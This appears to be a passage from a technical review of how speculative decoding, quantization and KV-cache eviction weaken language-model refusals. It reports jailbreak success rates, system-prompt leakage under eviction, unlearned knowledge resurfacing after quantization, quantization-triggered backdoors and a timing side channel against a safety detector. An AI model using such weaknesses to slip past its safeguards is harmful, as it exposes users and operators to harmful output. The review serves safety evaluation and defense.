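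The 6.67-point difference on AIME should be read with care because it amounts to two of the 30 problems in one year's exam. In more extensive tests, which paired a 72-billion-parameter Qwen target with a 0.5-billion-parameter draft, SpecCascade scored on average about one point lower on a mathematics test and a multilingual test, the same on programming, and slightly higher on tool use. Those tests used cut-offs between 10% and 90%, which would have excluded "comply" in the example from the allowed set. The losses were clearer with EAGLE-3 trees. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, typical acceptance scored 69.8% in mathematics, compared with 76.1% for its matched baseline, and 27.9% compared with 36.7% on the multilingual questions. It generated mathematics answers about 16% faster.

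Some errors come directly from the draft model. In one tool-use task, the target model wrote a square in Python notation as `x**2`, but SpecCascade accepted the draft model's `x^2`, which the grader rejected. This happened 14 times across different settings, and the reverse never happened.

Capping the draft's excess probability seems to protect accuracy. In an experiment on programming problems, mixing without a cap reduced the success rate from about 76% to between 50% and 66%. With a cap, it stayed above 75%, but the number of accepted tokens per pass barely rose. Good accuracy under lenience is weak evidence about safety. On the same programming problems, lenience settings from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced accuracy by well under a point on average, but in the refusal example, a setting of 0.2 raises compliance from 2% to 10%.

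### Longer replies

Relaxed verification can also fail to make the model faster if it lengthens the reply, so accepted tokens per pass reliably measures speed only when the reply length stays the same. If a rule multiplies the tokens per pass by $g$ and the reply length by $\lambda$, it multiplies the number of target passes by $\lambda/g$.

Wang, Xu and colleagues measured tokens accepted per pass and reply length at temperature 1 for five relaxed rules, six benchmarks and twelve pairs of models, or 360 combinations. At each rule's loosest setting, the program accepted 1.34 times as many tokens per pass on average as under the strict rule, but the replies were 1.54 times as long. A few extreme cases inflate the average length. For example, one rule made a Llama model's replies 4 to 13 times as long with certain drafts. The median reply was 1.08 times as long. The median number of passes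 fell by 7%, but the relaxed rule needed more passes than the strict one in 114 of the 360 combinations. Accuracy fell by at least two points in 198 of the 300 combinations with a graded answer.

Most of the extra text was in the model's reasoning. The cause may be that relaxed verification accepts improbable tokens. In logs from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the tokens that only the relaxed rule accepted had a median target probability between 1% and 9% under four of the five rules, compared with 78% to 93% for tokens that both rules accepted. Raising the temperature under strict verification, which also lets in improbable tokens, lengthened the replies too. Wang, Xu and colleagues don't know why an unlikely token makes a model reason for longer. For safety, the low probabilities are more worrying than the extra length, because "comply" in the example is also an improbable token that only the relaxed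 rule accepts.

More replies also hit the length limit, a median of 11% compared with 4% under the strict rule. A safety evaluator should count these separately. A reply that stops in the middle of the reasoning contains no harmful answer, so a classifier may label it safe even if the model was about to comply.

The fifth rule, a form of SpecCascade, hardly lengthened replies and lost only half a point of accuracy on average, but it accepted few extra tokens. Replies also grew little when the draft model came from the same family as the target. Emara and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in Hibana. Seven of 1,784 answers hit a limit of 248,000 tokens under exact acceptance, compared with 26 at the fast mode's setting and 55 at a looser one. The fast mode's rule accepted 26% to 43% more tokens per pass, but when they added their optimizations one at a time for a single request,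 it increased overall speed by only 1%. A provider that used the rule would also take on a new source of safety risk.

### A direct safety measurement

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a relaxed method called SpecReason among its baselines. In SpecReason, the draft model writes a whole reasoning step, the target model grades it from 0 to 9, and the program keeps the step if the grade is high enough. The only criteria in *SafeSpec*'s grading prompt are whether the step is correct and follows logically, so an accurate step toward a harmful goal can get full marks.

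Xu and colleagues tried seven kinds of jailbreak, with 100 prompts for most of them. These are the average success rates:

| Target and draft | Target alone | Strict speculation | SpecReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 and 1.7 billion parameters | 65% | 65% | 67% |
| Qwen, 32 and 4 billion | 65% | 65% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70 and 8 billion | 51% | 50% | 57% |

Strict speculation made almost no difference, as the theory predicts. SpecReason helped attackers in one pair, helped the defense in another and changed little in the third. The two six-point differences are each about two standard errors, so neither is conclusive. An attack that manipulates the model's written reasoning showed the largest change, succeeding against the DeepSeek model 74% of the time instead of 46%. That result comes from only 50 prompts and is the most extreme of 21 comparisons.

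These results show that the effect of relaxed verification on safety depends on the draft model. They don't support a general claim that it makes models less safe, since a draft may be harder to jailbreak than its target. A lab that changes the draft under a relaxed rule has to repeat its safety tests, whereas under the strict rule it can check that the software is correct instead.

### Using a safer draft on purpose

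If a relaxed rule lets the draft influence the output, a provider can choose a draft that makes the output safer. Wang, Zhu and Cheng trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model to refuse even after a harmful opening, and used it as the draft for larger models that lacked this ability. Their method scores each candidate token with

$$p(x)+\alpha\,\bigl(q(x)-p(x)\bigr).$$

For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, this is the mixing rule again, with weight $\alpha$ on the draft. Suppose that after a harmful opening, the target refuses with probability 0.10 and the safe draft refuses with probability 0.95. At $\alpha=0.3$, the score for refusing is about 0.36, so greedy decoding still complies. At $\alpha=0.8$, the score is 0.78, so it refuses.

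Always using the higher value would make ordinary answers worse, because the draft model is much less capable. The program therefore tracks how often the two models agree. When many of the last seven tokens came from accepted drafts, it uses the lower value and chooses mostly from tokens that both models rank highly. When agreement is low, it uses the higher value and chooses from the top tokens of either model.

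With 20 harmful opening tokens, the attack's success rate fell from 34% to 6% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and from 69% to 10% for Vicuna. Generation was also 8% to 29% faster per token. False refusals by the Llama model rose slightly, from 20.0% to 20.8%, as judged by a language model. The 13-billion-parameter Llama model lost more capability, and its school mathematics score fell from 32.3% to 26.5%. All these results are for greedy decoding.

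SafeSpec, proposed by Xu and colleagues, adds a detector to SpecReason. A small network uses the target model's activations at the end of each drafted step to estimate whether the text is safe. If the safety score is too low, the program deletes the step, inserts a sentence telling the model to check for harm, samples 20 new steps from the draft model and keeps the one with the highest score. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with the smaller draft model, the average jailbreak success rate fell from 65% to 7%. False refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, rose from 1% to 10%. The score on difficult science questions was 52%, compared with 58% for the target alone.

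The new samples are essential because the detector raises many false alarms. A version that refused whenever the detector fired stopped nearly all attacks but refused 73% of the harmless XSTest requests. The results may be somewhat inflated because the detector's training data included jailbreaks made with DeepInception, one of the seven test attacks, although the underlying requests were different.

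SafeSpec made ordinary reasoning tasks about twice as fast, but it made replies to jailbreaks slower than they were without acceleration. An attacker could use this delay to learn whether a prompt had triggered the detector, and keep rewording it until the delay disappeared.

Both systems are designed to depart from the target model's distribution, so the target's test results don't cover their refusals or mistakes. The reference configuration has to include the draft model, the detector and every threshold. The tests should also cover attacks designed for these new parts, such as a prompt that keeps the two models in agreement on harmful output.

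## Lower numerical precision

Quantization stores a model's weights, and often its activations and KV cache, with fewer bits. It therefore changes the target model itself, whereas relaxed verification leaves the target's weights unchanged and lets a second model influence the output. A 70-billion-parameter model shrinks from 140 GB at 16 bits per weight to about 39 GB at 4.5 bits, so it runs on cheaper hardware and decodes faster. Studies disagree even on whether quantization makes models refuse more or less often.

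### Rounding with a shared scale

Take four weights: 0.42, −0.10, 0.03 and 0.70. Four bits can encode 16 values, and a common scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The program divides the largest weight by 7, which gives a step of 0.1, and rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of that step:

$$(0.42,\,-0.10,\,0.03,\,0.70)\;\to\;(4,\,-1,\,0,\,7)\;\to\;(0.4,\,-0.1,\,0,\,0.7)$$

It stores the four whole numbers and the step, and multiplies each number by the step when it needs the weights. Rounding changes no weight by more than half a step, but the 0.03 weight becomes zero.

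A single large weight makes the step coarser for all the others. If the last weight were 7.0, the step would be 1.0 and the other three weights would become zero. Programs therefore give each small group of weights its own scale. Storing a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for every 64 weights raises average storage from 4 to 4.5 bits per weight, and storing them for every 32 weights raises it to 5 bits. Floating-point formats such as FP8 also use scales, but their values lie closer together near zero, where most weights are. The label "4-bit" doesn't specify the group size or number format, so two 4-bit builds of the same model can contain quite different rounding errors.

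### What GPTQ and AWQ minimize

GPTQ and AWQ, two popular methods, try to preserve the output of each layer rather than the individual weights. They run some sample text, the *calibration data*, through the model and look for rounded weights $Q(W)$ that keep

$$\lVert WX-Q(W)X\rVert^2$$

small, where $X$ holds the inputs that the layer received. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error so far. AWQ finds the inputs that tend to be large and multiplies their weights by some factor before rounding, so that they lose less. Dividing the inputs by the same factor cancels the change.

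Suppose the four weights above receive the inputs 1, 2, 10 and 1 during calibration. The original output is 0.42 − 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.70 = 1.22. Plain rounding turns the third weight, 0.03, into 0, which removes 0.30 from the output. If GPTQ starts with the weight that has the largest input, it adjusts the other weights to make up for the missing 0.30. AWQ multiplies the third weight by 10, and the result, 0.3, needs no rounding.

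| Method | Effective weights | Output on the calibration input | Output if the third input is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.42, −0.10, 0.03, 0.70 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| Plain rounding | 0.4, −0.1, 0, 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GPTQ | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.7 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| AWQ | 0.4, −0.1, 0.03, 0.7 | 1.20 | 0.90 |

Both methods come within 0.02 of the original on the calibration input. On the other input, GPTQ does much worse than plain rounding, because its corrections fit only the calibration input. Real calibration uses many thousands of tokens, so the effect is milder, but the choice of text still matters. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) calibrated their models with 128 samples of Wikipedia text, which is unlikely to contain any refusals.

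### Weights, activations and the KV cache

The weights are rounded once, before deployment, so the error in each weight is the same for every prompt. The arithmetic often stays at 16 bits, in which case the speed-up comes from reading less data from memory.

Activations depend on the text, so the program has to round them again in every forward pass. Rounding them lets the processor do the multiplications themselves in low precision, which also speeds up prefill. A few activations are far larger than the rest, which makes rounding difficult. When Wee and colleagues used plain rounding to reduce both the weights and activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 4 bits, its *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7 to 118. Methods that first rotate or rescale the numbers to even out the large ones kept it between 8 and 10.

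Errors in the KV cache persist, so if rounding distorts the keys and values of a system instruction, every later token attends to the distorted version. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that some models suddenly lost safety and that perplexity did not reveal the loss. According to the paper, the damage depends on whether the parts of the activations that matter for refusal also have the largest values, which a quantizer has to accommodate.

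### Why a low average error can hide a lost refusal

As with batch-related rounding, a small shift can turn a refusal into compliance when the first token is nearly tied. Suppose "I" (the start of a refusal) leads "Sure" by 0.2 in logits, and quantization shifts the gap by 0.3 toward "Sure". Greedy decoding now picks "Sure", although its probability rises only from 45% to 52% and the KL divergence at that token is only 0.011 nats. Averaged over a 500-token reply with no other differences, that divergence is about 0.00002 nats per token, far below the 0.004 that Helcig and colleagues measured for their nearly lossless Llama.

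Most tokens have much wider margins, so a shift of 0.3 doesn't change them. An average over ordinary text mostly covers these tokens, so it is weak evidence about the few where refusal and compliance are nearly tied.

Wee and colleagues compared four objectives for choosing how to transform the 8-billion-parameter Llama before rounding. The version with the lowest squared error also scored lowest on SafetyBench, at 57.2%, compared with 62.6% for the original. This is suggestive at best, since two of the other versions scored only 0.3 and 0.8 points higher, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, which don't test whether a model refuses harmful requests.

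### Kadadekar's comparison of quality and refusal

Many developers check a quantized model's output quality first and test its safety only if something looks wrong. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined this shortcut with 51 combinations of model and format. The six models came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families and had about 1 to 7 billion parameters. The formats included AWQ, GPTQ and a series from the program llama.cpp, from Q8_0 (about 8 bits) to Q2_K (about 2). The safety prompts were the same kinds used in Kadadekar's study of speculative decoding.

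In nine cases, quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline or improved, while refusals fell by at least 10 points. In a tenth case, quality fell by slightly more than 2 points. Quality here means BERTScore, which compares a reply with a reference answer using word embeddings.

| Model | Format | Quality, points | Refusal, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
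| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

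Seven of the ten are among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. Two more of those 11, both builds of a small Qwen model, lost both quality and safety, so a quality check would have caught them. None of the llama.cpp formats from Q8_0 to Q4_K_M changed the judged refusal rate by more than 2.73 points.

The largest drops may come from differences between inference programs rather than from quantization. With only one baseline per model, Kadadekar must have compared some builds across programs, because the llama.cpp files ran in Ollama while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ. Another program may, for example, mark the user's turn differently, and that alone can change how often a model refuses. The two most extreme results look like this kind of effect, because there is no obvious reason for rounding to 4 bits to raise a model's quality score by 8 points, and the score rose by almost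 the same amount under two different methods. A 16-bit baseline in each program would show whether quantization caused the drops.

The size of the drops also depends on how the replies are labeled. The table's refusal figures apparently come from matching typical refusal phrases. By the labels of Gemma 3, the Google model that served as the main judge, the largest change was 56.8 points, and no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points, so that Llama case would not meet the 10-point criterion. For one Mistral build, the refusal rates from phrase matching and from Gemma differed by 65 points. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 relabeled 11,470 replies and agreed with Gemma on 89.9% of them. Kadadekar reports that Claude's labels would not have changed the classification of any of the ten cases.

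Another headline result is weaker than it sounds. Kadadekar correlated quality with safety in 36 ways, and every time the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. If quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would show the same sign only about 3% of the time, so mixed signs are what one would expect. They are still reason enough not to use quality as a substitute for a safety test.

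Kadadekar also proposes a quick screen based on how refusals begin, because builds that refused less often tended to use more varied opening words. The screen flagged all ten cases for a full safety test and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized builds, but Kadadekar tuned it on those same builds. Checking only the change in refusal rate would have caught eight of the ten.

### Kaya's comparison with matched noise

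Quantization could affect refusals only because it disturbs the weights, in which case any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested this with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Kaya specified the main tests before collecting the data, but recorded them in a private repository, not a public registry.

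The study used two kinds of prompts. In the "forced start", Kaya gave the model one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which the model continued. In the "free start", the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply itself. All replies used greedy decoding and stopped after 128 tokens. Another language model judged whether each reply complied with the request.

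Kaya first tested an 8-bit copy because it predicts text almost exactly as well as the original. In the forced start, the label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts for the three models, but the rate of harmful replies changed by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none of them significant. Running the original twice gave identical text, so the software did not cause the label changes. Different batch sizes produce the same kind of flipping between near-ties. The noise-floor formula gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points for the change in the harmful-reply rate when labels change on 10% of 562 prompts.

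The 4-bit copies roughly doubled the churn, and two of them also changed the rate:

- In the forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Of the 101 prompts whose label changed, 68 became harmful and 33 stopped being harmful.
- In the free start, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreaks instead of 45.0%. On 54 prompts only the original complied, and on 13 only the 4-bit copy did.

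The third model, Qwen3-4B, had no significant shift in either test. Nor did the two affected models shift in the other test.

The Llama model didn't get better at recognizing harm. It also refused harmless jailbreak-style requests more often (15.2% compared with 9.5%), although Kaya hadn't planned this comparison and didn't correct it for multiple testing.

The size of the Qwen shift is uncertain. Kaya also labeled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which copy produced each reply. Based on these labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The judge seems to have missed many replies that hit the length limit just as they began to comply.

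To separate the size of the rounding error from its pattern, Kaya calculated the error $E$ in every weight and added altered versions of it to the 16-bit model. The "mirror" version subtracts $E$. The shuffled versions reorder the errors within each group of weights, and the Gaussian versions replace them with random noise of the same overall size.

| Change to the 16-bit weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
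|---|---|---|
| Rounding error | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Half of it | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice as much | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The entries are percentage-point changes in harmful or compliant replies. The six random versions average +0.4 for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, while the real error has a clear effect that grows with its size and apparently reverses when its sign is flipped. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error. At half strength, the error reduced the Llama model's compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points but hardly affected how well it predicted text (0.005 nats per token), so a quality check would probably miss the change.

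However, individual random versions also moved Llama, one by −7.3 points and another by +6.5. The standard deviation across the six is about 5 points, so the real error's −10.7 is not far outside what random noise can produce. Kaya's confidence intervals cover the choice of prompts but not the choice of noise, and six versions are too few to tell whether rounding errors have a special effect on refusals or act like any other random noise. Either way, an operator can't know the effect of a particular build without testing it.

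The other formats are just as unpredictable. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, damaged text prediction the most in all three models. It left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start rate unchanged but reduced Llama's compliance with jailbreaks by 16 points. AWQ reproduced the Qwen shift but not the Llama one, and llama.cpp's Q4_K_M produced neither.

### What the refusal direction reveals

Some researchers trace refusal to a single direction in a model's activations. The further a prompt moves the activations along this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. Neither study supports using this direction to check whether quantization has damaged refusal, which would let a lab run the check without generating any replies.

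In Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds, the direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original's, even where the refusal rate had apparently collapsed. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this difference was no larger in the dangerous builds. One would also expect the internals to be this intact if part of the collapse came from the inference software.

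Kaya measured the activations' position along the direction at the start of the reply. The 4-bit Qwen model's activations had shifted away from refusal and the 4-bit Llama model's slightly toward it, as their behavior would suggest. But the activations of a Gaussian version of Qwen had shifted nearly as far without the model becoming more compliant, and those of the Llama version with doubled error had shifted opposite to what its behavior would suggest, even though its behavior changed the most.

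### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested Llama-3.2-3B, with very different results. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ reduced refusals by 21 to 23 points. Kaya found that AWQ did not significantly change compliance and that GPTQ reduced it by 5.2 points.

Differences in the prompts explain some of this. Kadadekar combined plain harmful requests with jailbreaks, while Kaya's free-start test used only jailbreaks, of a different kind. But Kaya also tried the 562 harmful requests without a forced start, and the default 4-bit Llama complied with 4.4% of them, compared with 6.4% for the original. A drop in refusals as large as Kadadekar's would have been obvious in that test.

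More of the difference probably comes from how the builds were made, run and scored. AWQ and GPTQ are methods that different programs implement with different calibration text and settings. Kaya compared each build with an original run in the same software, and used a judge with a separate label for incoherent replies. Phrase matching counts any reply without a typical refusal phrase as compliance, even if it is nonsense. Quantization sometimes fails, and Kaya excluded a GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-3B because it predicted text so much worse than the original (by 9.3 nats per token). Phrase matching might have made that build look very unsafe.

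Neither study found a reliable shift with the milder formats, 8-bit and Q4_K_M. These formats are therefore a sensible default for small models, but they still need testing, especially since Kadadekar's procedure rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds on other grounds.

### Larger models and native low precision

We can infer little about frontier systems from either study. Kadadekar's largest models have 7 billion parameters and Kaya's has 4 billion, and both studies concern the kind of conversion people use on their own computers.

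The best evidence from a much larger model comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for each token. Reflection AI released it in 16-bit, FP8 and NVFP4 versions. The FP8 version uses 8-bit weights, activations and KV cache. NVFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format with a scale factor for every 16 values, and the NVFP4 version uses it only for the experts.

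| | 16-bit | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused or redirected | 88.9% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Harmless requests answered | 81.5% | 81.6% | 82.1% |

These differences are small and inconsistent in direction. The rates are reported without confidence intervals or churn, and they combine areas of harm, so a loss in one area could cancel out a gain in another. Still, drops as large as the biggest ones in Kadadekar's table would have been obvious.

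Beam also shows that the average error can be sizable without affecting refusals. On long programming sessions, the NVFP4 version diverged from the original by 0.029 nats per token, about seven times as much as Helcig and colleagues' compressed Llama, and the most likely token differed between the two versions of Beam 3.2% of the time. Reflection AI compared such divergences to choose among several ways of making the NVFP4 version. This is reasonable for preserving general behavior but does not replace the refusal test.

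OpenAI's gpt-oss, by contrast, has a native 4-bit format. When a lab tests the model in that format, it tests the 4-bit weights themselves rather than a 16-bit original that they approximate. Converting these weights to 16 bits loses nothing, since 16-bit numbers can represent every 4-bit value exactly, but converting them to a different 4-bit format adds rounding error that the tests didn't cover.

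### Unlearned knowledge can return

Developers sometimes use *unlearning*, a form of training meant to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a model. Unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly to preserve everything else, and rounding can undo these changes. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44. With a 4-bit step of 0.1, both values round to 0.4, so the 4-bit model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. With 8 bits, the step would be about 0.0055, and the two values would stay distinct.

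*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), as cited by Wee and colleagues, reports that models can recover up to 83% of unlearned information after quantization. This is an exception to the rule that an upper bound on a model's capabilities still holds after a change that makes the model slightly worse. If a lab's safety case relies on unlearning, the lab has to test the quantized model for the unlearned information.

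*Jagged Robustness* (2026) notes that someone can also design a model's weights so that it behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization.

### Repairing a quantized model

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Q-resafe* to retrain the quantized model to behave more like the original. For each prompt, both models write a reply, and training teaches the quantized model to prefer the original's. The method updates only the weights that seem most important for safety, which it finds by multiplying each weight by its effect on the training loss. On a 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, updating the top 60% of weights reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 42.2% to 1.8% and took 1.2 hours of processor time. Updating the top 20% took half an hour but reduced the rate only to 13.9%.

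It is unclear how much of the repaired damage came from rounding. Three of the four quantization methods that Chen, Zhang and colleagues assessed also fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning can weaken refusals on its own. With harmless training examples, these three methods raised the success rate from 0.3% to 17–42% at 4 bits and 15–42% at 8 bits. If rounding were the main cause, the 8-bit rates should have been much lower. With ten harmful examples in the data, the 4-bit rate rose to 71–85%, so a lab should check this data as carefully as any other training data.

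AWQ, the fourth method, involves no fine-tuning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attacked the model by varying its sampling settings. At the worst setting for AWQ, the attack succeeded 42.4% of the time on the 4-bit model and 25.1% of the time on the 16-bit model. Keeping the safety-critical weights at 16 bits lowered the 4-bit model's rate to 25.0%. But if "safety-critical" again meant 60% of the weights, the model would average about 11 bits per weight and lose most of the memory savings.

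Other methods build the repair into quantization:

- Wee and colleagues choose the transformation before rounding so that the result stays close to the safety-trained model and away from the version before safety training. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this raised the SafetyBench score from 57.5% to 60.1%, about half of what 4-bit quantization had cost. Some of the gain may come from picking the best setting, because a slightly different one reached only 58.1%.
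- Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use 8-bit quantization to repair damage from earlier fine-tuning. They adjust the rounding so that harmful prompts produce activations that are easier to distinguish from harmless ones. The average rate of harmful replies fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, with less than one point of lost accuracy.

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent the damage instead. After ordinary safety training, they repeatedly disturb the weights at random and move them toward values where the safety loss stays low despite the disturbance. They focus on the layers where noise and quantization do the most harm.

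This kind of repair doesn't restore the original model that was tested. After Q-resafe, the Llama model scored 7.1 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, while the 16-bit original scored 6.65, so the training had changed more than the model's refusals. A lab that repairs a quantized model has to treat the result as a new model and test it for needless refusals as well as harmful replies.

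## Discarding or skipping context in attention

Quantizing the KV cache keeps every entry but stores it less precisely. An operator can save more memory or computation by permanently deleting some entries (eviction) or by skipping some at each new token (sparse attention). Both methods are approximate, unlike prefix caching and FlashAttention, which use every entry. The deleted or skipped entries may include those for the operator's instructions or for the words that make a request recognizably harmful.

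### How eviction works

Each layer has several *attention heads*, which compute attention in parallel with their own queries. For each head or layer, an eviction program goes through four steps:

1. Score every cached entry by how much later tokens are likely to need it.
2. Keep the entries with the highest scores, up to a fixed budget.
3. Delete the rest.
4. At the next token, apply the softmax to the remaining entries only, so that their weights again sum to one.

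If four entries have attention weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and the program deletes the last one, the other weights become 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158.

Eviction policies differ mainly in the score. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, compared five of them:

| Policy | Entries it keeps |
|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first four tokens and the most recent ones |
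| H2O | Those that get the most attention, on average, from the tokens after them |
| SnapKV | The last few tokens and those that they attend to most |
| TOVA | Those that the final token attends to most |
| K-Norm | Those with the shortest key vectors, which tend to attract more attention |

StreamingLLM ignores the content of the text. It keeps the first four tokens because models attend to them unusually strongly, whatever they are.

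### The error in one head

Let $a_i$ be the attention weights and $v_i$ the values before the deletion. The deleted entries $D$ have a total weight of $e=\sum_{i\in D}a_i$. Write $\bar v_D$ and $\bar v_K$ for the weighted means of the deleted and the kept values. With all entries present, the head's output is

$$o=(1-e)\,\bar v_K+e\,\bar v_D.$$

After the deletion it is just $\bar v_K$, so the output moves by

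$$\bar v_K-o=e\,(\bar v_K-\bar v_D).$$

The error is small if the deleted entries had little weight, or if their values resembled those of the remaining entries. But $e$ depends on the query, and an attention-based policy estimates $e$ from earlier queries, while the error occurs at later ones.

Suppose a bank's system prompt tells its assistant not to disclose the prompt. For simplicity, let each value in an attention head be a single number that pushes the model toward refusing. The cached entries for this instruction have an average value of 10, and all others have a value of 0. While the model answers a question about opening hours, the head puts 2% of its attention on the instruction, so its output is 0.2. Evicting the instruction's entries changes the output by only 0.2, so they look like good candidates for eviction. Then the customer asks the assistant to repeat its instructions.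 The head would have put 60% of its attention on the evicted entries and produced an output of 6, but its output is now 0. The error is 30 times as large as it was at eviction, and the program can't recover the entries without processing the prompt again.

In a real model, the deletion may do less damage than this. If the program evicts entries after processing the whole prompt, the model computed the remaining keys and values while the deleted text was still present, so they already reflect it. But errors in a few heads may be enough to weaken refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that safety behavior can be concentrated in a few heads, and that additional training can spread it over more of them.

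### Leaked system prompts

Chen, Geh and colleagues tested the five policies on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, with greedy decoding. They used 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as answering in a particular language. Some instructions failed much sooner than others as the cache shrank. When prompts contained several instructions, the Llama model almost always used the right language under light compression by StreamingLLM, but its accuracy fell quickly as compression increased. Performance on prompts with a single instruction withstood more compression, so the difficulty of the instructions can't fully explain the failures.

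The researchers then turned the instructions into system prompts that began with a "defense", followed by a "directive". The defense told the model to answer "I can't assist with that request" if anyone asked about its instructions. The directive contained the ordinary instructions for the task. They compressed only the system prompt. To measure leakage, they asked the model to repeat all previous instructions and calculated how much of the directive reappeared in the same order in the reply.

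Most policies barely affected how well the models followed the directive, even at very high compression, but the defense failed at lower compression. An operator who tested only ordinary instructions would conclude that the compression was harmless.

Leakage was highest at intermediate compression. To see why, suppose the defense and the directive have 100 tokens each and StreamingLLM has to halve the cache. It keeps the first four tokens and the last 96, which leaves 4% of the defense and 96% of the directive. The model can then leak almost the whole secret because little of the instruction to protect it remains. With a budget of 40 tokens, only 36 tokens of the directive remain, so there is less to leak. The defense is still missing, so low leakage at extreme compression doesn't show that the model is safe.

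When the researchers put the directive first, the models soon stopped following it. StreamingLLM, H2O and SnapKV all favored whichever part came later:

- StreamingLLM does so by design.
- H2O averages the attention from all later tokens, which puts early text at a disadvantage because tokens mostly attend to their neighbors.
- SnapKV lets the last few tokens decide, and these belong to the second instruction.

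TOVA tended to keep the defense whichever part came first, perhaps because the defense was worded forcefully. K-Norm deleted nearly equal shares of both parts but still performed badly, so it must have deleted the wrong tokens within each part.

*Fair eviction* gives each instruction a share of the budget in proportion to its length. If $n_X$ and $n_Y$ are the lengths of the two instructions and $b_X$ and $b_Y$ the numbers of entries kept, it requires

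$$\frac{b_X}{n_X}=\frac{b_Y}{n_Y}.$$

In the example with 200 tokens, StreamingLLM would then keep the first four tokens, the last 47 of the defense and the last 49 of the directive. Chen, Geh and colleagues also tried *whitelisting*, which prevents the program from deleting the key phrase in the defense. They scored each repair by averaging the gain in directive accuracy and the reduction in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Fair eviction improved StreamingLLM by 0.22 on Llama and 0.18 on Qwen. It improved the other four policies by only 0.01 to 0.05, and some of these gains were smaller than the stated uncertainty. On Qwen, whitelisting improved those four policies by 0.07 to 0.12, much more than fair eviction did, but someone has to choose the protected words.

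Both repairs require knowing where each instruction begins and ends. That is easy for a fixed system prompt, the only case tested, but much harder when the program deletes cache entries during a long conversation. The defense was fragile even with the full cache, since a model disclosed its instructions in a separate test with prompts of 3,000 to 4,000 words.

### Jailbreaks under eviction

The instruction to keep a system prompt secret exists only as text, so eviction can delete it. A refusal learned in training is stored in the weights, but it still depends on the model recognizing the request as harmful. In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) studied how eviction affects such refusals using FastKV, which passes all tokens through the early layers but only the most attended ones through the later layers. They attacked Llama 3.1 8B with AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write fluent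 jailbreaks, and repeated each test with ten random seeds.

When FastKV kept 25% of the tokens, the average attack success rate rose from 0.440 to 0.506 for attacks written by the same Llama model, and from 0.299 to 0.632 for attacks written by a Mistral model. Ni and Lao think the text wrapped around the harmful request attracts most of the attention, so FastKV deletes some of the harmful words and leaves the later layers with too little evidence to refuse.

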